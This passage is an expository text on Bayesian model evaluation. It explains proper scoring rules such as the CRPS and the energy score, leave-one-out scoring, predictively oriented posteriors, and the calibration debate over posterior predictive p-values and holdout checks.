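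In the example from the table, this version gives the too-narrow $N(0, 0.25)$ a better score than the true distribution when it uses six or fewer draws. The best-scoring normal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.83 with ten draws and 0.998 with 1,000, instead of the true value of 1. The bias seldom matters for Bayesian analyses, which usually produce thousands of draws, but it matters for weather forecasts made from a few simulations and for software that uses a handful of draws at each step of fitting a model.

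Comparing every pair among 10,000 draws would take about fifty million calculations, but both versions have an equivalent formula that only requires sorting the draws.

### Would a repair need infinitely many moments?

The energy score extends the CRPS to outcomes with several components, such as wind speed at several places. It replaces the absolute difference with the ordinary distance between two points, written $\lVert\cdot\rVert$, raised to a power $\beta$:

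$$\mathrm{ES}(P, y) = \mathrm{E}\lVert Z - y\rVert^{\beta} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{E}\lVert Z - Z'\rVert^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 2$$

With one component and $\beta = 1$, this is the CRPS. The power has to stay below 2. Squared distance gives

$$\mathrm{E}(Z - y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{E}(Z - Z')^2 = \mathrm{Var}(Z) + (y - \mathrm{E}[Z])^2 - \mathrm{Var}(Z) = (y - \mathrm{E}[Z])^2$$

because the average squared distance between two draws is twice the variance. Only the squared error of the mean is left. That score is proper but not strictly proper, since the first four predictions in the table would all tie.

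Gressmann and colleagues objected that repairing the loss of draws with further summaries would take "an infinity of moments", meaning averages of powers of $Z$. That is true of lists of moments, but the CRPS repairs the absolute loss with one extra term and is strictly proper for all distributions with a finite mean. The energy score with $\beta = 1/2$ is strictly proper even for some distributions whose tails are too heavy for a mean to exist.

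Absolute distance succeeds because $\mathrm{E}|Z - y|$, as a function of $y$, determines the whole distribution of $Z$. Its slope at any point is the probability below that point minus the probability above it. For squared distance, the same function is a parabola that depends only on the mean and variance, so no correction can recover the rest of the distribution.

Gneiting and Raftery had already described this repair in 2005. Gressmann and colleagues, who cite them for much of their theory, include "integrating a discrete loss applied to binary cut-offs" in their chapter on partly discrete distributions, and this is how the CRPS works. They are right to object to the ordinary loss of draws, but too pessimistic about repairing it.

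A strictly proper rule may still penalize some errors only slightly. Suppose two quantities each follow $N(0, 1)$ with a correlation of 0.8. The expected energy score with $\beta = 1$ is 0.843 for the true distribution and 0.868 for a forecast that treats the two as independent, which is only 3% higher. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the variogram score as a response to this weakness. It compares the predicted and observed differences between pairs of components. It isn't strictly proper, so it works best alongside another rule.

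### When the rules disagree

The CRPS and the logarithmic score both rank the true distribution first, but of the two wrong normal distributions, the CRPS ranks the one that is too narrow higher, while the logarithmic score ranks the one that is too wide higher.

The logarithmic score and the CRPS differ most on surprising outcomes. An outcome of 2 is four standard deviations from the centre of the narrow distribution, whose logarithmic score is 8.23, compared with 2.11 for the wide distribution. The CRPS is 1.72 for the narrow distribution and 1.20 for the wide one. This gap is much smaller because the CRPS depends on how far the predictions were from the outcome, and the narrow distribution's were only about 2 away.

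More data will not settle the disagreement, because these are already expected scores. Krüger and colleagues consider the choice between the two rules subjective, while Waghmare and Ziegel advise choosing a rule that suits the application. An insurer that could be ruined by an event the model gave almost no probability has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. For someone whose losses are proportional to the size of the error, the CRPS is closer to the actual loss. But the CRPS is in the units of the data, so noisy cases can dominate its average. A perfect forecast for an outcome with a standard deviation of 10 gets ten times the penalty of a perfect forecast for one with a standard deviation of 1.

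### Scoring outcomes the model has not seen

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters no incentive to misreport their distributions, but it can still reward a model for overfitting the outcomes used to score it. For example, a model that placed a narrow spike on every observed value would get an excellent logarithmic score on those values and a very poor one on new data.

The simplest solution is to hold out some data when fitting the model and average the score over them. Gressmann and colleagues add that one model's average means little on its own, so the analyst should also score a baseline that ignores the predictors. The analyst should score both models on the same test cases, because the difference in score on each case varies less than the scores themselves. In the normal example, the true distribution's CRPS is lower than the narrow one's by 0.046 on average, and the difference has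 a standard deviation of about 0.13, so about thirty test cases are enough to put the average difference two standard errors from zero.

Improvement over the baseline can be reported as the difference in average score, which stays proper when the underlying rule is proper. A percentage improvement resembles the skill scores used in meteorology, which Gneiting and Raftery warn are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

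With little data, holding out a large part of it is wasteful. Leave-one-out cross-validation instead predicts each observation from a model fitted to all the others. The child's ten flips show what this changes:

| Model | Average logarithmic score on the fitted flips | Leave-one-out average |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown probability of heads, uniform prior | 0.507 | 0.596 |
| Fair coin | 0.693 | 0.693 |

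When one of the two heads is left out, the model fitted to the remaining flips gives heads a probability of 2/11 instead of 0.25. Leaving out a tail lowers the probability of tails from 0.75 to 8/11. The fair-coin model's predictions don't depend on the data, so its score stays the same. About half of the fitted model's apparent advantage came from testing it on the same flips used to fit it.

Fitting a large model once for every observation could take days, but there is a shortcut. The posterior distribution without observation $y_i$ is proportional to the full posterior divided by $p(y_i \mid \theta)$. The analyst can therefore keep the draws from the full posterior and give each one a weight of $1/p(y_i \mid \theta)$. This technique, called importance sampling, leads to the estimate

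$$p(y_i \mid y_{-i}) \approx \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{p(y_i \mid \theta_j)}\right)^{-1}$$

where $y_{-i}$ stands for all the data except $y_i$. For one of the child's heads, $p(y_i \mid \theta)$ is simply $\theta$. The average of $1/\theta$ over her Beta(3, 9) posterior is 5.5, and the inverse is 2/11, as it should be. The same weights, applied to simulated outcomes, give a leave-one-out CRPS.

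The estimate becomes unreliable when a single observation strongly influences the posterior. If the child had seen only one head, the weights for that flip would have infinite variance, because draws of $\theta$ close to zero would get very large weights. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, the usual remedy, replaces the largest weights with values from a fitted distribution. The shape of that distribution also shows when the weights are too uneven to trust. The analyst can then refit the model without that observation.

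Leave-one-out scoring also assumes that the other observations don't reveal the held-out value. In a daily series, the values just before and after a held-out day are often enough to predict it closely, so a model meant for forecasting should be scored only on data later than the data used to fit it.

### What a score leaves out

Krüger and colleagues stress that scoring rules are for comparing models. They point to other tools, including posterior predictive checks, for finding out whether a model is misspecified.

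The lowest achievable score depends on how unpredictable the outcomes are, which the analyst doesn't know. An average CRPS of 0.610 could come from the too-narrow forecast in the table or from a perfect forecast of outcomes with a standard deviation of 1.08, so the analyst can't tell from the score alone whether the model needs fixing.

Waghmare and Ziegel describe a way to split the expected score that helps with this:

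$$\text{expected score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty is the expected score of a forecaster who knows only the overall distribution of outcomes. Discrimination is the improvement available from telling cases apart, and miscalibration is the loss from stating the wrong distribution for cases that received the same forecast. The narrow forecast has a miscalibration of 0.046 and an uncertainty of 0.564. The perfect forecast of the noisier outcomes has no miscalibration and an uncertainty of 0.610. But the analyst has to estimate these parts from many cases, and can't tell from even a large miscalibration term whether the forecast has the wrong spread, the wrong skewness or some other fault.

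Scores are especially poor at detecting errors in the probabilities of rare extremes. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, under weak conditions, there is always a distribution with different tail behavior whose expected score is arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. A flood planner could therefore choose the model with the best average score and still have badly wrong probabilities for a once-in-a-century flood.

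### Fitting a model to the score

If a proper score measures what the user wants, the analyst can also fit the model by minimising it. Minimising the average logarithmic score over a model's parameters is the same as maximum likelihood. Recent work chooses a distribution over parameter values, rather than a single set of values, based on how good its combined predictions are.

Ordinary Bayesian inference does something slightly different. Let $Q$ be any distribution over the parameters, and let $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, \text{prior})$ measure how far it departs from the prior. The Bayesian posterior is the $Q$ that minimises

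$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int -\log p(y_i \mid \theta)\,dQ(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, \text{prior})$$

The first term is the average score of individual parameter values. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, replace it with the score of the averaged prediction:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \int p(y_i \mid \theta)\,dQ(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, \text{prior})$$

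Their general method also allows other proper scoring rules and a different weight on the prior. The two formulas here differ only in the order of the logarithm and the average, but this has a large effect when the model is wrong. As data accumulate, the prior term matters less in both formulas. The first is then usually lowest when $Q$ puts all its probability on the single best parameter value, while the second can be lower for a mixture of values if the mixture predicts better than any one of them.

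*Predictive variational inference* (Lai, Linero and Yao, 2026) develops a similar method and gives a simple example. The model assumes that outcomes follow a normal distribution with unknown mean $\theta$ and a standard deviation of 1, but the true standard deviation is 2. With enough data, the Bayesian posterior concentrates at $\theta = 0$, and its predictions remain half as wide as they should be. The paper's method instead converges to a normal distribution for $\theta$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}$, so the predictive variance is 3 + 1 = 4, which matches the data. The expected logarithmic score (lower is better) is 2.92 for the Bayesian prediction and 2.11 for the new one.

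When the model is correct, both methods converge on the true parameter value. McLatchie and colleagues prove that, in this case, the new posterior's expected predictive loss exceeds that of conventional methods by at most an amount that shrinks roughly as $\log(n)/\sqrt{n}$. They also prove that the new posterior does better in large samples when some mixture of parameter values predicts better than any single value.

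Another test of the predictively oriented posterior used data on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. The task was to predict each one's redshift, which astronomers use to estimate distance, from its brightness at several wavelengths. A standard Bayesian regression gave overconfident intervals at nominal levels above 90%, because the redshifts had a long upper tail. The predictively oriented posterior had much better coverage and a better logarithmic score in tenfold cross-validation.

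### Can the fitted spread locate a fault?

Because the new posterior stays wide only when the model is wrong in certain ways, both groups suggest using its width to diagnose misfit. Lai and colleagues tried this on voter turnout among 68,643 respondents to a US survey in 2000. A model with the same income effect in every state produced wider posteriors for some states, including Alaska and Kentucky. They took this as a sign that the effect should vary by state, and when they let it vary, those two states did have different slopes. The researchers who studied income and voting had made the same kind of change after looking at graphs of the misfit.

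The width is harder to interpret in data on 5,988 golf putts, which both groups analysed. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from distance. They found two peaks in the posterior for the effect of distance and suggested there might be two groups of golfers. But each putt is a single success or failure, so the score depends only on the average success rate at each distance. Those averages could come from two groups of golfers or from a single curve that isn't logistic. The second explanation looks more likely, because Lai and colleagues found that a model based on the geometry of the shot fitted the data well, with a narrow posterior.

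Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the best distribution of parameters may not be unique. If a normal model has an unknown mean and an unknown standard deviation, variation in either one can explain extra spread in the data. Adding a term that pulls the solution towards the prior or the ordinary posterior makes the answer stable, but the data still don't determine which explanation is right.

Fitting to the CRPS also works for simulators whose likelihood can't be calculated, as long as the software can compute how each simulated result changes with the parameters. Lai and colleagues used a version of the score for images to fit 10,000 simulated microscope pictures of a protein that opens to different degrees. Their method recovered the two-peaked distribution that had generated the pictures, while the Bayesian posterior collapsed to a single degree of opening. This score doesn't reward an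 algorithm for ignoring real variation, unlike the median distance that some simulator researchers reported.

Computation is the main practical obstacle. McLatchie and colleagues write that simple versions of their sampling algorithm are infeasible for models with many parameters and need careful tuning. Lai and colleagues restrict the search to a convenient family of distributions, which is faster but may exclude the best distribution.

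Neither method can repair every fault, because mixing parameter values can add spread to the predictions but can't remove it. The regression model in the Edward paper assumed noise with a standard deviation of 1 when the real value was 0.1, and no mixture of regression weights would make its predictions narrower. A predictively oriented posterior would concentrate on a single set of weights, just as it does for a correct model, so you couldn't tell from its width that the assumed noise was ten times too large.

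## Does the posterior predictive p-value measure how good a model is?

The posterior predictive p-value does not measure how good a model is. A value near 0 or 1 shows that the model seldom reproduces one feature of the data, but 0.5 is no better than 0.3, and neither value measures how well the model predicts. A single p-value is also hard to interpret because it can't be read on the same scale as one from an ordinary significance test.

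### Fitting and testing with the same data

The p-value of an ordinary significance test is calibrated, meaning that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely if the model is correct. Values below 0.05 then occur in 5% of studies, so a researcher who gets one knows how surprising it is.

Posterior predictive p-values usually lack this property because the calculation uses the observed data twice, first to determine the posterior distribution that generates the replicated data, and again to compute the value that the analyst compares with the replications. Fitting the model to the observed data makes the replications look more like those data.

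In the simplest case, the p-value is always the same. Suppose that $n$ observations come from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\theta$ and known variance $\sigma^2$, and that the prior for $\theta$ is flat. The posterior for $\theta$ is then a normal distribution centred on the observed mean $\bar{y}$, with variance $\sigma^2/n$. The mean of a replicated data set has the same amount of sampling variance on top of that:

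$$\bar{y}^{\text{rep}} \mid y \sim N\!\left(\bar{y},\ \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

This distribution is symmetric around $\bar{y}$, so half of the replicated means lie above the observed one. The p-value is therefore 0.5 for every possible data set when the test statistic is the sample mean.

In *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2023) show that this can hide a serious error. They fit the normal model to data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. As the sample grows, the p-value for the sample mean approaches 0.5, as it does for normal data.

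Other statistics behave differently, depending on how closely they follow the fitted parameters. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura derived large-sample results in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models* (2000). If the statistic is perfectly correlated with the posterior mean of the parameters, the p-value goes to 0.5 whether or not the model is correct. If the statistic is independent of the posterior mean, the p-value is calibrated. For the child's coin, the number of heads was close to the first case and the number of switches was closer to the second.

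### How far from uniform can the p-value be?

Xiao-Li Meng, one of Gelman's co-authors on the 1996 paper, proved a general result in 1994. Suppose that the analyst knew the true value of $\theta$. The p-value for a continuous discrepancy would then be

$$Q(\theta) = \Pr\left[D(y^{\text{rep}};\theta) \ge D(y;\theta) \mid \theta, y\right]$$

and it would be calibrated. Because the analyst does not know $\theta$, the posterior predictive p-value averages $Q(\theta)$ over the posterior distribution. Averaging leaves the mean at one half but tends to reduce the variation. More precisely, Jensen's inequality implies that for any convex function $h$, the expected value of $h(p)$ is no larger than it would be for a uniform variable $U$.

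This limits how often a correct model can get a low p-value. For a threshold $\alpha$ of at most one half, take $h(p) = \max(2\alpha - p,\, 0)$, which is at least $\alpha$ whenever $p \le \alpha$. Then

$$\alpha \Pr(p \le \alpha) \le \mathrm{E}[h(p)] \le \mathrm{E}[h(U)] = 2\alpha^2$$

and dividing by $\alpha$ gives $\Pr(p \le \alpha) \le 2\alpha$. If nature draws the parameters from the prior and the data from the model, a p-value below 0.05 therefore occurs at most 10% of the time.

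*Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson, 2014) proves that the p-value can reach this limit. In one of its examples, a particle moves along a straight track that ends in a loop. Suppose the straight part has length 0.9 and the loop 0.1, and the particle travels a random distance, uniform between 0 and 1. If it reaches the loop, it is equally likely to go clockwise or anticlockwise. The observer sees only where it stops, and the discrepancy is the distance travelled.

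If the particle stops 0.02 clockwise from the entrance, it has travelled either 0.92 or 0.98. The chances of going at least that far are 0.08 and 0.02, which average 0.05. Every other stopping point in the loop also gives 0.05. One particle in ten stops in the loop, so an analyst who rejects the model at 0.05 will reject a correct model 10% of the time.

Such cases arise only when the discrepancy depends on the parameters and the posterior leaves those parameters uncertain. For everyday models, Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson observe the opposite problem, in which p-values cluster near 0.5 and rarely lead to rejection. They found no general limit on how tightly the values can cluster. A cautious analyst who gets 0.03 can double it to 0.06, but has no similar rule for judging whether 0.3 is ordinary or alarming.

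Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, raise this problem with Newcomb's measurements of the speed of light. In a textbook, Gelman and others had checked whether the middle of the distribution was symmetric by comparing the distances of the 6th and 61st ordered values from the model's mean. They reported a p-value of 0.26 from 200 simulations and concluded that chance could easily explain any asymmetry. Hjort and colleagues get 0.208 with a million simulations, but object that nobody can tell whether this is surprising without knowing which values a correct model tends to produce.

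### An observation of 500

Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, argues that a p-value that stays near 0.5 can be what an analyst needs. In his example, the model has a single observation $y$ from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and $\theta$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $A = 100$. The observed value is 500.

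Box's prior predictive check indicates a problem with the model. The prior predictive distribution of $y$ is centered near 0 with a standard deviation of about 100, so 500 is five standard deviations out. The probability of a value at least that high is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$.

The posterior predictive check finds nothing unusual. The posterior mean is $500 \times A^2/(A^2+1)$, or 499.95, and a replicated observation has a variance of about 2. The p-value is therefore

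$$p = \Phi\left(-\frac{500 - 499.95}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.486$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable lies below a given value. To bring the p-value down to 0.025, the observation would have to exceed 28,000.

Gelman then varies the width of the prior. The table uses his formulas.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Posterior mean | Posterior predictive p-value | Prior predictive p-value |
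|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 499.80 | 0.444 | $8 \times 10^{-24}$ |
| 100 | 499.95 | 0.486 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 500 | 500.00 | 0.499 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 500.00 | 0.500 | 0.46 |

The posterior mean and the posterior predictive p-value hardly change, but the prior predictive p-value goes from extreme to ordinary. Gelman does not want a measure of fit that changes so much with a choice that barely affects the fitted model.

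### The dispute over calibration

In *P Values for Composite Null Models*, Bayarri and Berger (2000) consider it a defect to use the data twice, and they propose two replacements for the posterior predictive p-value. One, the partial posterior predictive p-value, removes the information in the test statistic from the data before fitting the model, which restores calibration in large samples. But Moran and colleagues point out that it can be difficult to compute, that the analyst has to repeat the work for every statistic, and that it can become the prior predictive check if the statistic contains everything the model learns from the data.

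The critics and their commentators disagreed about what double use means. In their *Rejoinder* (2000), Bayarri and Berger report that Michael Evans and Hal Stern took opposite positions. Evans held that the only way to avoid double use is to fit the model to one part of the data and test it on another.

Greenland defends the critics' view in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*. A test should reject a correct model no more often than its stated error rate, and should reject a wrong one as often as possible. A p-value that clusters around 0.5 fails the second requirement. Greenland compares the check to testing a classifier on its own training data, which makes the classifier look more accurate than it is. He also points to the formula $\Pr[T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y]$, where $y$ appears on both sides of the conditioning bar.

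Gelman replies that by this reasoning the expression $y^2$ also uses the data twice. He interprets the p-value as an ordinary conditional probability. A value of 0.4 means that, if the model is right, there is a 40% chance that tomorrow's replication will exceed today's result. Across many studies with correct models and a p-value of 0.4, the replication would exceed the original result 40% of the time.

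Both sides can therefore call their p-values calibrated. For the normal mean with a flat prior, 0.5 is an accurate forecast because half of the replicated means will exceed the observed one. But a forecast that is the same for every data set cannot help find a bad model. Gelman accepts this because he does not want to reject a false model whose predictions fit the data. In his view, a model that will always match the sample mean has no fault in that respect, and an analyst who is worried about another feature of the data should test that feature.

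Greenland would want a warning about the observation of 500, even though the prior hardly affects the result. He argues that the prior's small effect is reassuring only if the rest of the model is correct. If someone typed 500 instead of 5.00, the posterior will be tightly centred near the wrong value, and the p-value of 0.486 will not help anyone detect the mistake.

The exchange ended without agreement. Gelman thought Greenland's extra check a good idea but refused to make it a rule.

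Gelman's second example supports the critics. A researcher models 1,000 values as normal but has observed only ten, which are clearly skewed. The check works well if the researcher computes the skewness of those ten values. If the researcher instead fills in the other 990 from the model and computes the skewness of all 1,000, the p-value will almost certainly be close to 0.5, because the model generated 99% of the "data" as well as all of the replications. Gelman concedes that this second check is useless and that a recalibrated p-value would do better. He advises against discrepancies that rely heavily on values imputed from the model.

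### Recalibration and what it costs

Hjort and colleagues keep the posterior predictive p-value but change its scale. They ask how often a correct model would produce a p-value as low as the one observed:

$$p_{\text{cal}} = \Pr\left[\,p(Y) \le p(y)\,\right]$$

Here $Y$ is a data set drawn from the prior predictive distribution. To estimate this probability, the analyst draws parameters from the prior, simulates a data set, fits the model to it and computes its posterior predictive p-value. The analyst repeats this many times and checks where the original p-value falls among the simulated ones. By construction, the result is uniformly distributed when the prior and the model are both correct.

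Recalibration can change the p-value a lot. In one example from Hjort and colleagues, ten observations have a standard deviation of 1, and the prior for their mean is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The discrepancy is the squared distance between the sample mean and $\theta$. The posterior predictive p-value cannot exceed 0.515 here. If the sample mean lies two standard deviations from the value that the prior predicts, their formula gives a p-value of 0.46, which suggests no problem with the model, but recalibration lowers it to 0.046. At three standard deviations, recalibration lowers the p-value from 0.39 to 0.003.

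Recalibration is slow because the model must be refitted to every simulated data set. If each fit takes ten minutes, 1,000 data sets take about a week. The method also needs a prior that the computer can draw values from, which rules out flat priors on an unlimited range. Robins and colleagues' version simulates the data sets from the posterior predictive distribution instead, but it still requires refitting.

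Estimating the p-values from too few replications can also spoil the result. In the example with $y = 500$, the whole signal is the difference between 0.486 and 0.5. With 1,000 replications, each estimated p-value has a standard error of 0.016, which is larger than that difference.

Recalibrating with the prior predictive distribution also makes the p-value sensitive to the prior again, which Gelman objects to. For $y = 500$, the recalibrated p-value equals the prior predictive p-value in the table. Hjort and colleagues consider this sensitivity a strength because they think the check should assess the prior and the model together.

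More seriously, recalibration can't add information that the original p-value lacks. Moran and colleagues apply both versions of recalibration to the normal model, again with the sample mean as the statistic. The recalibrated p-values are uniform when the data are normal, as they should be, but also when the data come from the Cauchy distribution, so the analyst still cannot detect the error. Recalibration solves the problem of interpreting a p-value, but the analyst still has to choose a statistic that is sensitive to the error.

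### Why is 0.5 no better than 0.3?

If a p-value is calibrated, a correct model is as likely to get a value near 0.3 as one near 0.5, so the difference between them is not evidence about the model. If it is not calibrated, a correct model may nearly always get a value close to 0.5, and 0.3 could suggest that the model is wrong. But a wrong model can also get 0.5, as the Cauchy data show.

Ranking models by their p-values fails even when every p-value is calibrated. In the earlier example, outcomes come from $N(0, 1)$ and a known variable $x$ explains 40% of the variance. One model uses $x$ and predicts the correct distribution for the remaining noise, while the other ignores $x$ and predicts the correct overall distribution. If the analyst checks each model using the sum of its squared errors divided by its predicted variance, both p-values are uniform, and which one is higher is random.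 The logarithmic score does separate the models, with expected values of 1.16 for the first and 1.42 for the second.

The p-value also depends on the size of the data set, so a worse model can get a higher p-value if it is checked on less data. If a model assumes a noise standard deviation of 1 and the true value is 1.02, this check will typically give about 0.002 with 10,000 observations. If the true value is 1.2, a much larger error, it will typically give about 0.09 with 20 observations.

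P-values also don't reliably reveal overfitting. Moran and colleagues simulate a regression with 50 observations and 100 predictors, using a prior that pulls the coefficients towards zero, more weakly the wider it is. When they make the prior very wide, the model overfits and its coefficients end up far from the true ones. The posterior predictive p-value stays close to 0.5 for every width they try, so someone using it to choose a prior would have no reason to avoid the widest one. Neither recalibrated version of the p-value rejects the overfitted models, but a check on held-out data does.

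### Checking one model with another model's data

Another way to compare models is to test whether their predictions are distinguishable. *The Posterior Predictive Null* (Moran, Cunningham and Blei, 2022) proposes a check that simulates data from one fitted model and tests another model on them. If the second model's check does not distinguish these data from that model's own replications, the two models make the same predictions as measured by the test statistic.

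They demonstrate this on points in a plane that form three clusters. The candidate models are mixtures of one, two, three or four normal distributions, and the test statistic is the likelihood of the data under the model. All four models pass an ordinary predictive check, even the one with a single component, because its predicted likelihoods vary so much that the observed likelihood is not extreme among them. With p-values from held-out data, the three-component model gets 0.42 and the four-component model gets 0.45. Choosing the model with the higher p-value would add an unnecessary component.

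The posterior predictive null check gives a more useful result. Data simulated from the one- and two-component models fail the check for the three-component model, so the third component makes a difference. Data from the three-component model pass the check for the four-component model, so adding a fourth makes no difference, and an analyst who prefers simpler models would choose three components.

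For models that differ in kind and not just in size, Moran, Cunningham and Blei suggest running the check in both directions:

- If each model's data pass the other's check, the models are equivalent for these statistics, and the analyst can keep both or choose the simpler one.
- If data from model A pass the check for model B but not the reverse, they recommend A.
- If neither passes, each model captures something that the other misses.

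The check measures how similar models are to each other, not how close they are to reality. Two models with the same fault will produce similar data and pass each other's checks, so each model has to pass its own check on real data first. The preference for fewer components comes from the analyst rather than the check. Moran, Cunningham and Blei present the method as a supplement to model selection.

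### Tuning a model with the p-value

P-values have had some success as a guide for choosing a setting within one model. Generalised Bayesian inference is a modification of Bayes' rule for models that are known to be wrong. It raises the likelihood to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, called the learning rate:

$$p_\lambda(\theta \mid y) \propto p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)^\lambda$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the data. Values in between give the data less weight, which helps if the model overestimates how much information the data contain.

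*Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (Zafar and Nicholls, 2024) applies this to a model that infers a word's meaning from the words around it, such as whether "bank" means a river bank or a financial institution. The model assumes that the surrounding words are independent once the meaning is fixed. In real text they are still related, so the model treats each passage as stronger evidence than it is.

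Zafar and Nicholls define their p-value as the share of replicated data sets with a lower likelihood than the observed text, computing the observed likelihood at the posterior mean of the parameters. A value near 1 suggests overfitting, because the fitted parameters match the real text better than the model usually matches its own simulations. Lowering the learning rate $\lambda$ loosens the fit and reduces the p-value, so they choose the lowest rate that keeps the p-value above 0.1. They chose that threshold using three Ancient Greek words and then tested the rule on ten English data sets. People had labelled the meanings in these texts, so the Brier score could measure how accurate the predictions were.

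In all ten, the chosen learning rate gave a better Brier score than ordinary Bayesian inference. The results for the first of five samples of passages containing "bank" show how the two numbers move:

| Learning rate | p-value | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.863 | 0.135 |
| 0.6 | 0.428 | 0.128 |
| 0.4, chosen by the rule | 0.114 | 0.124 |
| 0.2 | 0.009 | 0.118 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.122 |

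The p-value closest to 0.5 belongs to one of the worse settings, and the best predictions come with a p-value of 0.009, which would lead most analysts to reject the model. In several other data sets, the best score also came with a p-value below 0.05. The rule worked because it lowered the learning rate but stopped before the inferred meanings became indistinguishable, which happened for "bug" just one step below the chosen rate of 0.5.

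The rule has no theoretical guarantee, and it depends on the model overfitting in this way. When Zafar and Nicholls tried it on simple linear models with simulated data, the observed likelihood did not tend to be too high at $\lambda = 1$. Lowering the learning rate could then move the observed likelihood further from the replicated values, and the p-value did not help to choose the rate.

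## Does checking against held-out data solve the problem?

In large samples, checking against held-out data solves the calibration problem, because the analyst compares the model with observations that weren't used to fit it. The analyst still has to choose a good test quantity and has fewer observations for fitting. The three main versions are the holdout predictive check, which splits the data once, split predictive checks, which can split the data many times, and leave-one-out checks, which hold back one observation at a time.

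### Fitting on one part and testing on another

The holdout predictive check of Moran and colleagues has three steps:

1. Divide the data into a fitting part, $y^{\text{obs}}$, and a held-out part, $y^{\text{new}}$.
2. Fit the model to $y^{\text{obs}}$ alone.
3. Simulate replicated data sets the size of the held-out part, and report the share whose test statistic is at least as large as that of $y^{\text{new}}$.

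This share estimates the p-value

$$p = \Pr\left[\,T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y^{\text{new}}) \mid y^{\text{obs}}, y^{\text{new}}\right]$$

We can see why this works in the normal model with known variance $\sigma^2$ and a flat prior, where the ordinary p-value for the sample mean is always 0.5. If each part has $n$ observations, the fitted mean and the held-out mean each have sampling variance $\sigma^2/n$, so their difference has variance $2\sigma^2/n$. The replicated means vary around the fitted mean with the same variance. If the model is correct, the held-out mean is therefore like one more replicated mean, and the p-value is uniform.

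Moran and colleagues prove that the same reasoning holds in large samples for any test statistic that is approximately normal, as averages usually are. The proof assumes that the observations are independent, that the statistic's expected value changes smoothly with the parameters, and that the posterior approaches a normal distribution of the usual width around a good estimate. With limited data, calibration is only approximate. *Goodness of Fit for Bayesian Generative Models with Applications in Population Genetics* (2025), which uses a holdout check, explains that the replicated data come from an estimate of the best-fitting model and so do not quite follow the real data's distribution.

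Small changes to the procedure can make the check uncalibrated. A 2019 version of the method averaged over all the new data sets that might arise instead of using the held-out one. For the normal mean, a correct model would get a p-value below 0.05 only about 0.2% of the time. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) showed by simulation that this version was not calibrated, and Moran and colleagues replaced it.

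### Does the holdout check find more faults?

A calibrated test is useful only if it also has power, meaning a high probability of rejecting a wrong model. The ordinary p-value for the sample mean could not distinguish Cauchy data from normal data, even after recalibration, but the holdout p-value can. The mean of Cauchy data does not converge as the sample grows, so the means of the two parts still tend to differ widely, while the normal model predicts that they get closer. If the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 and each part has 100 observations, a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the model about 91% of the time. With 10,000 observations in each part, the rejection rate is about 99%.

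Moran and colleagues also tried the check on three more realistic models. In the regression with 100 predictors, Box's prior predictive check also rejected the overfitted models, but only at wider priors than the holdout check did. Their theorem does not cover the discrepancy used here, the scaled sum of squares, but over 100 simulated data sets the holdout p-values were still roughly uniform when the prior was narrow enough to prevent overfitting.

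For documents, the researchers used latent Dirichlet allocation, a model that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. They simulated 100,000 documents of about 300 words each from a model with 10 topics, then checked the fitted model on another 1,000. They used half of each document to infer its mixture of topics and the other half to test the model, using the likelihood of the words as the test quantity. The holdout p-values were approximately uniform, but the ordinary ones were not.

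Moran and colleagues then fitted the model to 100,000 *New York Times* articles with different numbers of topics. The ordinary p-value stayed close to 0.5 up to 1,000 topics. The holdout check began to reject the model beyond 200 topics, where the model was overfitting, but it did not reject models with very few topics. Moran and colleagues suggest that the predictions of such models are so spread out that real documents do not look unusual.

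The factor model, probabilistic principal component analysis, represents many measured variables as linear combinations of a few hidden ones, plus noise. With 1,000 observations from a linear process, the ordinary p-values clustered around 0.5, while the holdout p-values were more spread out, though not exactly uniform. When the true relationships were curved, the ordinary check rejected the model in 12.6% of simulations and the holdout check rejected it in 63.2%, still missing the fault more than a third of the time.

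### One split or many?

Li and Huggins arrived at the same check independently and call it a single split predictive check. They also worked out its power, which depends on whether the fitted model can match the expected value of the test statistic. If it can't, the probability of rejection approaches 1 as the data grow. If it can, the probability of rejection in a two-sided test at the 5% level levels off at

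$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1.96}{\rho}\right)$$

where $\rho$ compares the real variability with the variability that the model predicts. For the normal model and the sample mean, $\rho$ is the true standard deviation divided by the assumed one. If the data are twice as variable as the model assumes, the check rejects it 33% of the time, however many observations there are. If they are half as variable, it rejects the model less than 0.01% of the time. Cauchy data have infinite variance, which makes them an unusually easy case for a single split.

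To overcome this limit, Li and Huggins propose a divided check:

1. Divide the data into $k$ groups, called folds.
2. Run a separate single split check within each fold.
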